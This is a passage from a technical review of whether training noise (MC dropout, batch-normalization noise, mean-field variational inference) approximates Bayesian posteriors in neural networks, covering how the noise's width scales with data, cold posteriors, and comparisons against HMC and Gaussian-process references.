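| $N$ | Exact posterior, or $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
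| 31 | 0.18 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.18 |

The fixed noise is too narrow for ten data points, right for 31, and 56 times too wide for 100,000. Underweighting the KL term also gives the wrong width, but the error settles at a constant factor because the width still shrinks at the right rate. The spread that minibatch sampling leaves in the weights is like the fixed noise in that it doesn't shrink as data accumulates, because SGD's temperature rises in proportion to $N$ when the learning rate and minibatch size are constant.

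### Copying the dataset

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stated this objection as a lemma about dropout. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and the program has to try actions whose value is still uncertain, so it needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. They showed that if a network is trained with a fixed dropout rate, copying the whole training set any number of times and retraining changes neither the best weights nor the distribution that dropout produces around them.

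The proof only requires writing down the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell_i(\theta, z)\big] + R(\theta),$$

where $z$ is the dropout mask and $R$ the regularizer. Copying the data leaves the average unchanged, and $R$ does not depend on the data.

The lemma therefore requires a regularizer whose coefficient relative to the average loss stays constant as the dataset grows. The coefficient of a prior, like that of the KL term, is $1/N$, so duplicating the dataset halves it and changes the best weights. Constant weight decay is common, so the lemma applies to many real training runs, but not to the objective used in the variational reading.

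When weight decay is constant, Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the label noise oddly gives a larger value as the dataset grows. With the settings used earlier, this noise adds 0.22 to the variance of every prediction at $N = 1{,}000$ and 0.44 at $N = 2{,}000$.

Learned noise also stops shrinking if the regularizer has a constant weight. In the running example, if the KL term has a constant weight $c$ beside the average loss, the best variance is $c/(1+c)$ for every $N$. Setting $c = 0.001$ gives the right width only at $N = 1{,}000$. With a weight of $1/N$, learned noise shrinks as data accumulates, but the noise from dropout at a fixed rate still does not.

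A small linear network analyzed by Osband and colleagues makes this clear. It has $d$ units and predicts a single number, $f = \sum_i z_i \theta_i$, where each $z_i$ is 1 with probability $\pi$ and otherwise 0. With squared error and a penalty $\rho\sum_i\theta_i^2$, every weight ends at the same value:

$$\theta_i = \frac{\bar y}{1 + \pi(d-1) + \rho/\pi}.$$

(The paper prints $\rho/d$ for the last term, but setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho/\pi$.) The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the prediction over random masks then satisfy

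$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{d\,\pi}}.$$

This ratio does not depend on $N$ or $\rho$. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread is 3.3 per cent of the prediction after ten examples and after ten million. The $1/N$ weighting weakens the penalty as data accumulate, which allows larger weights and makes the spread slightly wider in absolute terms.

The spread also depends on the size of the number being predicted. In the running example with 1,000 numbers, this network has a spread of 0.17 if $\bar y = 5$ and 0.0033 if $\bar y = 0.1$. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.032 in both cases.

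Verdoja and Kyrki (*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, 2021) derived the same variance without the penalty and compared it with trained networks of 500 units. They drew 3,200 numbers with mean 10, once with standard deviation 1 and once with 10. The table compares their results with the variance of the exact posterior for the mean under a wide prior.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Predicted variance | Measured variance | Exact posterior variance |
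|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The data are a hundred times more variable in the second case, and the posterior variance rises by the same factor, while the dropout variance rises by less than a third at either rate. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gaps between prediction and measurement to sampling noise. Since they used a million draws, a more likely cause is that training left the weights slightly unequal, which increases the variance. They did not vary the number of examples in these experiments, so only the formula supports the claim that the dropout variance is independent of $N$. In a deeper network trained on noisy data around a constant, the dropout variance vanished if the last layer had a bias term, because training set the weights to zero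 and the network predicted the constant with the bias alone.

Osband and colleagues prove that a spread that does not shrink with data leads to bad decisions. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. It uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws one set of parameters from its current beliefs and takes the option that looks better under that draw. If the draws come from a posterior, they become more concentrated as payoffs accumulate, and mistakes become rare. If they come from dropout, with 100 units per option and a dropout rate of 0.1, each estimate keeps a standard deviation of about 0.017, and the program picks the worse option about a third of the time, however many payoffs it has observed.

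In *Bayesian Dropout*, Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015) deliberately keep the dropout rate constant, defining the method by the constraint that "the dropout distribution is not inferred from data". Their posterior has the same form as the Jensen posterior described earlier, so it narrows with more data while the mask distribution stays fixed. They point out that ordinary Bayesian inference would find the masks that best explain each example, and so remove the robustness dropout is meant to provide.

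### New examples instead of copies

Real datasets grow by gaining new examples, which change the trained weights. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested whether measured epistemic uncertainty falls as a dataset grows. They trained classifiers with two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 0.3 on between 0.5 and 100 per cent of the training images, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. Average epistemic uncertainty on test images fell in 100 per cent of the steps from one set to the next larger one for handwritten digits (MNIST), 92 per cent for house numbers (SVHN) and 77 per cent for the photographs of CIFAR-10.

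The uncertainty measured with fixed-rate dropout usually falls as data accumulates, although nothing makes the noise itself smaller. One likely reason is that the classifier becomes more confident. Suppose the score of the correct class leads by 1 and the noise on that lead is 10 per cent of its size. The probability of that class is then 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If more training raises the lead to 10, the noise on it grows tenfold, but the probability is so close to 1 that its standard deviation is only about 0.0001. A network that became overconfident from too little data would show the same fall in measured uncertainty.

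The test of Fellaji and colleagues checks only the direction of change. For Bayesian linear regression with $k$ uncorrelated features, prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ and label variance $\sigma^2$, they give the epistemic variance as

$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2},$$

so for large $N$, ten times as much data should leave a tenth of it. The formula also grows with the number of parameters. Dropout almost never followed this second pattern: larger networks had lower uncertainty in nearly every comparison. The linear dropout network behaves in the same way, because its variance falls roughly as $1/d$ when the noise of many units averages out.

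Fellaji and colleagues prove that the exact posterior's uncertainty falls on average with new data, and conclude that the failures must come from a poor approximation of the posterior. That conclusion is too strong, because their average is over labels distributed as the model predicts. Real labels may differ from those predictions and raise the uncertainty even if inference is exact. Such increases should be temporary, though, and some of the deviations are systematic. In Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, dropout at a rate of 0.5 gave uncertainty that fell steadily with more digits, but rose and fell on CIFAR-10. In ensembles of ten separately trained networks, uncertainty also rose up to about a thousand images before it fell.

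### Minibatch size as the source of uncertainty

In batch normalization, the width of the noise depends on the minibatch size, which people usually choose for speed and memory. Mukhoti and colleagues showed how much this choice can change the uncertainty estimates of Monte Carlo batch normalization. They trained three image classifiers with minibatches of different sizes and used 20 random minibatches to make predictions with each. They measured epistemic uncertainty on test images like those used in training and on images from an unrelated dataset, where it should be high.

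| Network and training data | Unrelated images | Minibatch sizes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32 to 512 | 93.7 to 95.5 per cent |
| ResNet-50, Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 32 to 2,048 | 93.4 to 94.0 per cent |
| VGG-16, Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 32 to 2,048 | 94.3 to 94.9 per cent |

As the minibatches grew, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, barely changed, but epistemic uncertainty fell. At sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 it was almost zero for both Fashion-MNIST networks and no longer separated clothes from digits. The noise model predicts this fall, since going from 32 to 2,048 divides the variance of the batch mean by 64. A posterior would have had the same width at every minibatch size, because the training data were the same throughout.

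Mukhoti and colleagues reply on behalf of the method that one should treat the minibatch size as a variational parameter and search for the value that optimizes the variational objective. They add that it must grow without limit as the dataset does. The running example gives the rate. Suppose that the noise on $w$ is the difference between the mean of a random minibatch and the mean of all $N$ numbers. If one draws the minibatch without replacement, the variance of this noise is

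$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-1},$$

which equals the posterior variance $1/(N+1)$ at $M = (N+1)/2$. The right minibatch is half the dataset, about 500 numbers out of 1,000 and 50,000 out of 100,000.

In real networks, by contrast, most layers would need smaller minibatches. Shekhovtsov and Flach learned scale noise that, in eight of nine layers, was at least seven times as large as the noise of batch normalization with minibatches of 32. Batch normalization's noise varies as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the minibatch size, so matching even a factor of seven would take minibatches of less than one image. The last layer would need about 280 images, so no single minibatch size fits all the layers. Searching for $M$ also requires computing the KL term, which changes with $M$.

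### Fitting the dropout rate

The corresponding reply for dropout is to learn the dropout rate. In the running example with Gaussian dropout, $q$ has variance $\alpha m^2$. If $\bar y = 0.1$, matching the exact posterior requires $\alpha = 0.10$ at $N = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.0010$ at $N = 100{,}000$. These values correspond to dropout rates of 9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, so the rate must fall almost in proportion to $1/N$.

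*Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces dropout's on-off mask with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can adjust each layer's dropout rate along with the weights. In one experiment, a model learned to predict the motion of a cart with a pendulum while gathering data. Earlier work had fixed this model's dropout rate at 0.1. The learned rates fell as data accumulated, as did the epistemic uncertainty about the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle.

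This answers the objection from the duplication lemma if the regularizer is weighted by $1/N$. Osband and colleagues accept that it improves the approximation but note that nothing guarantees how fast the uncertainty converges or how close it is to exact inference. Each layer also has only one rate, although the data constrain its weights to very different degrees.

### Cold posteriors

All these comparisons take the exact posterior as the standard, but *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* gave a reason to doubt that standard for prediction. The researchers sampled the posterior of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and of a text classifier on film reviews, then repeated the sampling at temperatures $T$ below 1, which give a "cold posterior". Sampling at $T = 0.1$ amounts to having ten copies of the data and a correspondingly narrower prior.

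On CIFAR-10, averaging over the proper posterior at $T = 1$ gave worse accuracy and test loss than a single network trained with SGD. Both measures improved markedly below $T = 0.1$, and the average still beat the single network at $T = 0.0001$. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Many people had already been using cold posteriors, some unintentionally. Two of the four earlier sampling studies that the paper lists had cooled the posterior through coding errors. Work on variational learning often weighted the KL term by a half or a tenth, and in one case by as little as 0.00001.

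Cooling would hardly matter in the running example. With $N = 1{,}000$, replacing the exact posterior with its mean raises the expected loss on a new number by about 0.00000025. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering does not affect predictive performance. A large effect from cooling with 50,000 images therefore suggests a problem with the model or the approximation.

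The researchers tested several explanations for the cold-posterior effect. On artificial data drawn from the model's own prior, their sampler did best at $T = 1$ and agreed with a more exact method, so a faulty sampler was an unlikely cause. The effect was the same for minibatch sizes from 32 to 256. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn from a standard Gaussian prior tended to assign nearly every image to the same few classes. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect.

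Data augmentation may also explain the cold posterior effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cold posteriors are unnecessary and can hurt performance, and attributed the effect largely to augmentation. Randomly flipped and shifted images carry more information than the originals, so counting each image once may understate the evidence. However, later work found that the effect can persist when one treats augmentation in a principled Bayesian way.

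The likelihood may also assume more label noise than there is, because people who build benchmark datasets tend to remove ambiguous images. In the running example, suppose the numbers have variance 0.1 but the model assumes 1. The correct posterior variance is then about $0.1/N$, which is what the wrong model gives at $T = 0.1$. Here cooling corrects for the model's error, and the variance still shrinks as $1/N$.

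### When learned noise shrinks too slowly

For variational learning there is a further explanation that applies even if the prior and likelihood are right. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, studied mean-field learning, in which $q$ gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, as in the method of Blundell and colleagues. They prove that in linear regression with a prior of equal width for all weights, the predictions from such a $q$ are on average too uncertain on inputs like the training data, even though $q$ itself is known for being too narrow.

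The earlier example with two weights, one training input and a label variance of 1 shows both errors. The best independent Gaussians have variance 0.5 for each weight, because the data and the prior each contribute 1 to the precision. The sum of the weights, which is the prediction on the training input, then has variance 1 instead of the exact 0.67. The difference between the weights, which the data do not constrain, also has variance 1 instead of the exact 2.

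More weights make the problem worse. Rewrite the single parameter of the running example as a sum of $P$ weights,

$$w = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_P}{\sqrt P}, \qquad \theta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The prior on $w$ is still $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and its exact posterior variance is still $1/(N+1)$. Under the best independent Gaussians, though, each weight gets only a share $1/P$ of the evidence, and the variance of $w$ becomes

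$$\frac{1}{1 + N/P}.$$

| Number of weights $P$ | Standard deviation of $w$, $N = 1{,}000$ | $N = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

With 10,000 weights and 1,000 numbers, learned noise with the proper KL term stays close to the prior. Restoring the right width would take a temperature of about 0.001. Odgers and colleagues prove that, as the number of weights grows to infinity with the data confined to a single direction, the predictive variance no longer falls below its prior value.

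These weights are perfectly redundant, which is an extreme case. As a first check on networks, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train a small network and a large one on a sine curve, and the large one gave wider uncertainty bands where it had data. The explanation cannot account for the original cold-posterior results, because those came from sampling, not from independent Gaussians.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven inference methods on three image datasets at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. They used no data augmentation, so augmentation cannot explain any effect they found. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for the two mean-field methods, including IVON, and mixed for the Laplace approximation. It was weaker for methods that train several networks together and push them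 apart. Switching between four families of prior made little difference. They kept the scale of each prior fixed and chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may have favoured accuracy over good uncertainty estimates. Even so, the pattern fits the analysis of Odgers and colleagues, and suggests that much of the benefit of cooling in variational learning comes from correcting the approximation.

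The temperature could also be fitted. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposes choosing it by maximizing a likelihood, and notes that colder is not always better. But a single temperature cannot correct both a variance that is too large and one that is too small. In the two-weight example, $T = 0.67$ gives the sum of the weights its exact variance but reduces the variance of the difference to 0.67, a third of what it should be. On regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 matched the exact predictions best on familiar inputs, while unfamiliar inputs always needed higher temperatures, often above 1. Tuning the temperature on held-out data from the same source therefore makes the noise too narrow for unfamiliar inputs, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

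## Does the spread match an exact posterior?

Training noise can also have the wrong shape. Under an exact posterior, a network's predictions vary most on inputs unlike the training data, which is the main reason to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Training noise of about the right size may still make predictions vary equally on all inputs.

The earlier model with two weights, which predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, shows how this happens. The prior and the label variance of 1 are as before, but the training set now has 1,000 examples with the input $(1,1)$ instead of one. These examples still determine only the sum of the weights. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction at the training input and at an input not in the training data.

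| | At $(1,1)$ | At $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.032 | 1.41 |
| Best independent Gaussians | 0.045 | 0.045 |

If the weights are independent with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, the prediction has variance $s_1^2x_1^2 + s_2^2x_2^2$, which stays the same when $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes sign. Dropout on $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives a variance of the same form, with $s_i^2$ proportional to the squared trained weight. Independent weight noise and dropout therefore both give the unfamiliar input the same uncertainty as the familiar one.

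### Dropout across a gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, looked for this behaviour in networks small enough to compare with Bayesian methods. Their data came from a sine wave added to a random quadratic curve. The inputs lay between −1.3 and 1.3, but the training set left out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted three models to 15, 50 and 150 points:

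- a network with two hidden layers of 32 rectified linear units and a dropout rate of 0.15;
- a Gaussian process;
- a Bayesian network with two hidden layers, whose posterior they sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The 95 per cent intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had almost the same width everywhere. Raising the label noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout intervals, but they were still no wider in the gap than elsewhere.

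A two-dimensional task gave the same result. The training points lay outside a circle, and the true function oscillated inside it. The Gaussian process had high variance inside the circle. The dropout network's variance was constant over the whole area, although its errors inside the circle were large.

The shape came closer to the Bayesian ones when Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random seeds. The networks' predictions were similar near the data and differed in the gap, so the combined intervals widened there. The shape came closer still when they left out dropout altogether. The Bayesian shape therefore came from differences between separately trained networks, and dropout noise partly hid it. This fits the result of Wenger and colleagues for linear models, in which an ensemble initialized with draws from the prior keeps the prior's uncertainty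 wherever there are no data.

The study was limited to small networks, and the researchers tuned the settings once and then kept the dropout rate fixed. The dropout network used rectified linear units while the sampled network used tanh units, so the two models could differ in the gap even with exact inference. In the two-dimensional task, the dropout network had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process only 500, chosen to give both a similar fit. The researchers compared the shapes of the distributions using plots and did not measure the distance between them.

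A different dropout rate would probably change the band's overall width more than its shape. Verdoja and Kyrki trained multilayer networks on noise-free curves with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. The band was wider at the higher rate, and at both rates it was widest where the curve had large values. They suggest not using dropout in the last layers when a network's outputs vary widely, because nonlinear layers after the dropout can weaken the link between the band's width and the size of the output.

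### Why independent noise cannot widen between clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Approximate inference needs a family of distributions that contains a good approximation to the posterior, and training that finds it. They show that, for a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, neither dropout nor independent Gaussian noise provides such a family.

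The proof for dropout is short. Let $a_i(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. If dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the noisy output weights are independent and the first layer is fixed, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so the square of its positive part is zero on one side and a parabola on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and a convex function on a line segment reaches its maximum at one of the ends. So if the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters of data, it is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them.

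The exact posterior avoids this limit because it includes correlations between the weights. Consider three hidden units that compute $\max(0, x+1)$, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$, with priors $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ on the three output weights and noise-free training points at $x = -1$, 1 and 2. Given these data, the weights can vary only in the proportion $1 : -2 : 1$. This variation adds a tent-shaped bump to the function that peaks at $x = 0$ and is zero at every training point. The posterior standard deviation is therefore 0.41 at $x = 0$ and zero at the training points.

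Now suppose the three weights are independent, with variances $s_1^2$, $s_2^2$ and $s_3^2$. The output's variance is $s_1^2$ at $x = 0$ and $4s_1^2 + s_2^2$ at $x = 1$, so its standard deviation in the gap is at most half that at the training point. Independent changes in the weights cannot cancel at $x = 1$, so the variance can be zero there only if it is also zero at $x = 0$.

When all weights have independent Gaussian noise, including those in the first layer, the bound is slightly weaker. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, and a third lies between them and closer to the origin than either, the variance at the third is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both outer points, it is at most 0.14 at the third. Practitioners often centre their inputs, which places the origin in the middle of the data. A similar bound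 holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at a right angle. The theorem does not cover every line, but Foong and colleagues found similar behaviour between random points.

These bounds depend only on the family of distributions, so a better prior, optimizer or regularizer cannot remove them. To check this, Foong and colleagues dropped the variational objective and trained 50-unit networks directly to match a variance curve with a bump in the middle. With both kinds of noise, the networks had too little variance near the centre and too much away from it.

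They also confirmed that exact inference does give a bump in uncertainty between clusters of data. On two clusters of points in the plane, they compared a sampled network of 50 rectified linear units with the Gaussian process that such a network becomes at infinite width. The two agreed almost perfectly, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Monte Carlo dropout and variational learning with independent Gaussians were as confident between the clusters as at them. All the networks in this comparison used the same activation function, which removes one of the doubts about the study by Djupskås and colleagues.

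### What depth changes

The networks of Djupskås and colleagues had two hidden layers, to which the proof does not apply. Foong and colleagues show that with two hidden layers both families can represent any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h$ as closely as one likes. The construction for Gaussian noise uses two units in the second hidden layer. Apart from a constant, one carries $g(x)$, with almost no noise. The other carries $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The output is then

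$$f(x) \approx g(x) + v\sqrt{h(x)}, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$. The argument for dropout is similar but harder, because one cannot switch off the noise on individual weights.

The result fails at every depth if dropout also acts on the inputs. When the network has a single input, dropout sometimes sets it to zero, and the output distribution is then the same for every $x$. The network therefore cannot be nearly certain at both of two points where its average predictions differ a lot.

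For networks with two or more hidden layers, the question is therefore whether training finds a good distribution. Foong and colleagues measured the ratio of the Gaussian process's standard deviation to the trained network's at 300 points on a line through both clusters. Between the clusters, the standard deviation from dropout and independent Gaussians was often about ten times too small. At the clusters it was somewhat too large, as Odgers and colleagues proved for linear regression. Adding layers did not make the standard deviations more accurate.

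In a further test, variational training started from a network whose mean and variance already matched a reference with high uncertainty in the gap. Training then removed this uncertainty, so the variational objective itself seems partly responsible for the missing uncertainty. For dropout, the network's width may be another reason. Dropout's construction needs enough units for the noise to average out, and 32 units per layer may be too few.

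A spread with the wrong shape can reduce accuracy when a model uses its uncertainty to choose its training data. Foong and colleagues tested this on a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Each model started with 5 labelled examples, then 50 times requested the label it was most uncertain about. The table compares the resulting test error with the error from choosing examples at random. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.

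| Model | Hidden layers | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Independent Gaussians | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Independent Gaussians | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, both approximate methods did far worse than random choice. The data formed clusters, and the model with independent Gaussians never selected a point from the clusters closest to the origin. With four layers, the uncertainty estimates neither hurt nor helped. The Gaussian process corresponds to the same kind of network with exact inference, so the approximation caused the failure.

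Other approximations may do better. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) pass Gaussian messages through the network instead of training it by gradient descent, and report uncertainty that widens where data are sparse.

### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

Larger networks need a different reference because the Gaussian process describes only the limit of infinite width. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the network's parameters as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log-posterior. HMC gives the particle a random push, simulates its path using gradients computed on the full dataset, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, this produces exact posterior samples.

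The researchers applied it to a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample required 70,248 gradient steps, which took roughly an hour on 512 specialized chips. They ran three chains and kept 240 samples from each. The whole computation took more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for the ordinary network.

They then measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced HMC's predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so 0.1 means that on average a tenth of the probability lies on different classes. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

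| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Independent Gaussians | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical learning rates | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

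The sampler SGLD was almost as accurate as HMC, yet they chose different classes for 8.5 per cent of the images. Matching a posterior's accuracy is therefore much easier than matching its predictions. The ensemble was not designed to approximate a posterior, but its predictions were about as close to HMC's as SGLD's were. Variational learning with independent Gaussians matched HMC worse than every other method except the single network.

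The comparison does not include dropout or batch normalization. Its networks use another method in place of batch normalization, because batch normalization makes the likelihood hard to interpret. But Gaussian weight noise of a fixed size belongs to the same family as the independent Gaussians in the table, and its width is not fitted to the data, so there is little reason to expect it to come closer to HMC than they do.

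### How exact is the reference?

HMC produces exact samples only in the long run, and nobody can prove that a chain has run long enough. For about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the three chains together varied hardly more than each chain did alone, which is some evidence that they had run long enough. However, some of the weights had clearly different distributions in different chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzed the samples on corrupted images and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8 per cent on some corruptions, far more than it differed between samples from the same chain. The HMC reference is therefore least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where the shape of the posterior matters most.

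Smaller networks can have the same problem. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks with one input to a wave of growing height and measured coverage, the share of test points where the true value lies inside a model's 95 per cent interval. In networks with one hidden layer, HMC was more accurate than variational learning with independent Gaussians, but its intervals were too narrow, and its coverage was close to zero on inputs beyond the training range. Variational learning with rectified linear units often had better coverage and was much faster. With 20 hidden units, one HMC run took as long as 35 variational runs.

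Sheinkman and Wade suspect that their chains explored only part of the posterior. This is plausible, since each chain had at most a few thousand samples, and averaging several runs did not help. But coverage does not measure closeness to the posterior. An exact posterior under an unsuitable prior can also miss the truth, and noise of the wrong shape can cover it by being wide enough. Their results therefore do not contradict those of Foong and colleagues, who checked HMC against the Gaussian process. Foong and colleagues did this only for networks with one and two hidden layers, because convergence was hard to ensure in larger ones.

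Independent Gaussians also failed badly in their experiments on networks with 1,000 or more sigmoid units, where the variational predictions returned to the prior regardless of the data. They cite an earlier proof that predicts this for sigmoid and similar activation functions as the width grows. The failure resembles the example with 10,000 redundant weights, where each weight received too little of the evidence to move from its prior.

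Sampling takes much less computation than it did in 2021. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that it now takes about as much as ordinary training if each chain starts from a trained network and many chains run in parallel. In one of the studies they summarize, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters of the language model Llama 3 and used the uncertainty to recognize unfamiliar text. A randomly chosen unfamiliar input received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the same model trained with SGD. The sampled model was slightly worse at predicting English text.

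*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 76,106 parameters. Sampling with ten chains took 14.4 minutes and gave a test log-likelihood of −0.515, slightly better than an ensemble of ten networks (−0.534). It also beat independent Gaussians (−0.841) and a Laplace approximation.

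These short chains use minibatches and stay close to their starting points, so they may differ from the posterior. The July 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats full-batch HMC as the reference and says that approximations that use less compute often differ substantially from it.

### When the posterior itself is a poor guide

On images corrupted by noise, blur, fog and similar effects (the last column of the image classifier table), HMC was surprisingly only about as accurate as a single network and clearly worse than every other method. On the most strongly pixelated images, it reached 44 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary network. A crude approximation does not explain this failure, since the methods further from HMC did better.

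Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In pictures of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, with value zero, so the first-layer weights that multiply them cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior equals their prior. When fog brightens the corners of a test image, each posterior sample multiplies the new pixel values by random weights drawn from the prior.

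Suppose a hidden unit is connected to 100 such pixels, the weight on each has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and fog sets all the pixels to 1. The unit's input then changes by a random amount with standard deviation 10. If the unit is rectified linear and its input was 0 before, its average output over the posterior rises from 0 to 4.0. The fog therefore changes the averaged prediction as well as its spread. In a single network trained with weight decay, the corner weights have shrunk to zero, so the unit's output does not change.

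The same happens whenever some combination of the inputs, such as the difference between the two inputs in this section's first example, never varies in training. Kobialka and colleagues reach a related conclusion about networks with more units than they need. How far a posterior spreads where data are missing therefore depends heavily on the prior.

The usual prior implies that a bright corner pixel probably has a large effect on which digit an image shows, which few people believe. Izmailov and colleagues replaced it with a prior that has low variance in the directions where the training images do not vary, and accuracy on shifted data improved. A second prior, which limits the sum of the weights, helped further with corruptions that make the whole image brighter or darker. Cooling the posterior improved results on some kinds of noise but worsened them on other corruptions, such as changed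 brightness. The Gaussian priors here are proper, unlike the log-uniform prior of Gaussian dropout.

This also explains why a poor approximation can be more accurate on shifted data. In the two-weight model, independent Gaussians give the unseen input a standard deviation of 0.045 instead of 1.41, so they add little randomness to the prediction. Dropout adds even less on the corner pixels, because weight decay brings their weights close to zero and multiplying them by a random mask keeps them there. Fog in a corner then barely changes the prediction or its spread. This is harmless if the corner doesn't affect the label, but if it does, the dropout spread won't show that the prediction may be wrong.

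## Are predictions averaged over training noise calibrated?

Someone who only needs trustworthy probabilities may not care whether the noise has the shape of a posterior, because they can compare the probabilities with what happened on held-out data. This check needs no Bayesian assumptions and works the same way for a sampled posterior, a dropout network or a table of past frequencies. Neither a good score nor a bad one therefore shows how close $q$ is to the posterior.

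In the running example with 1,000 numbers, noise of standard deviation 0.1 is three times as wide as the posterior, yet the 95 per cent prediction interval contains a new number 95.1 per cent of the time. If the numbers really have variance 4 but the model assumes 1, the exact posterior's 95 per cent intervals contain only 67 per cent of new numbers. Poor calibration would count against $q$ if the model and the prior were both right, because the exact posterior's predictions would then be calibrated on average, but for a real network nobody knows whether they are right.

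If averaging over noise improves the scores, the gain may come from training with noise or from the averaging. A much simpler correction might produce the same gain.

### A correction with one parameter

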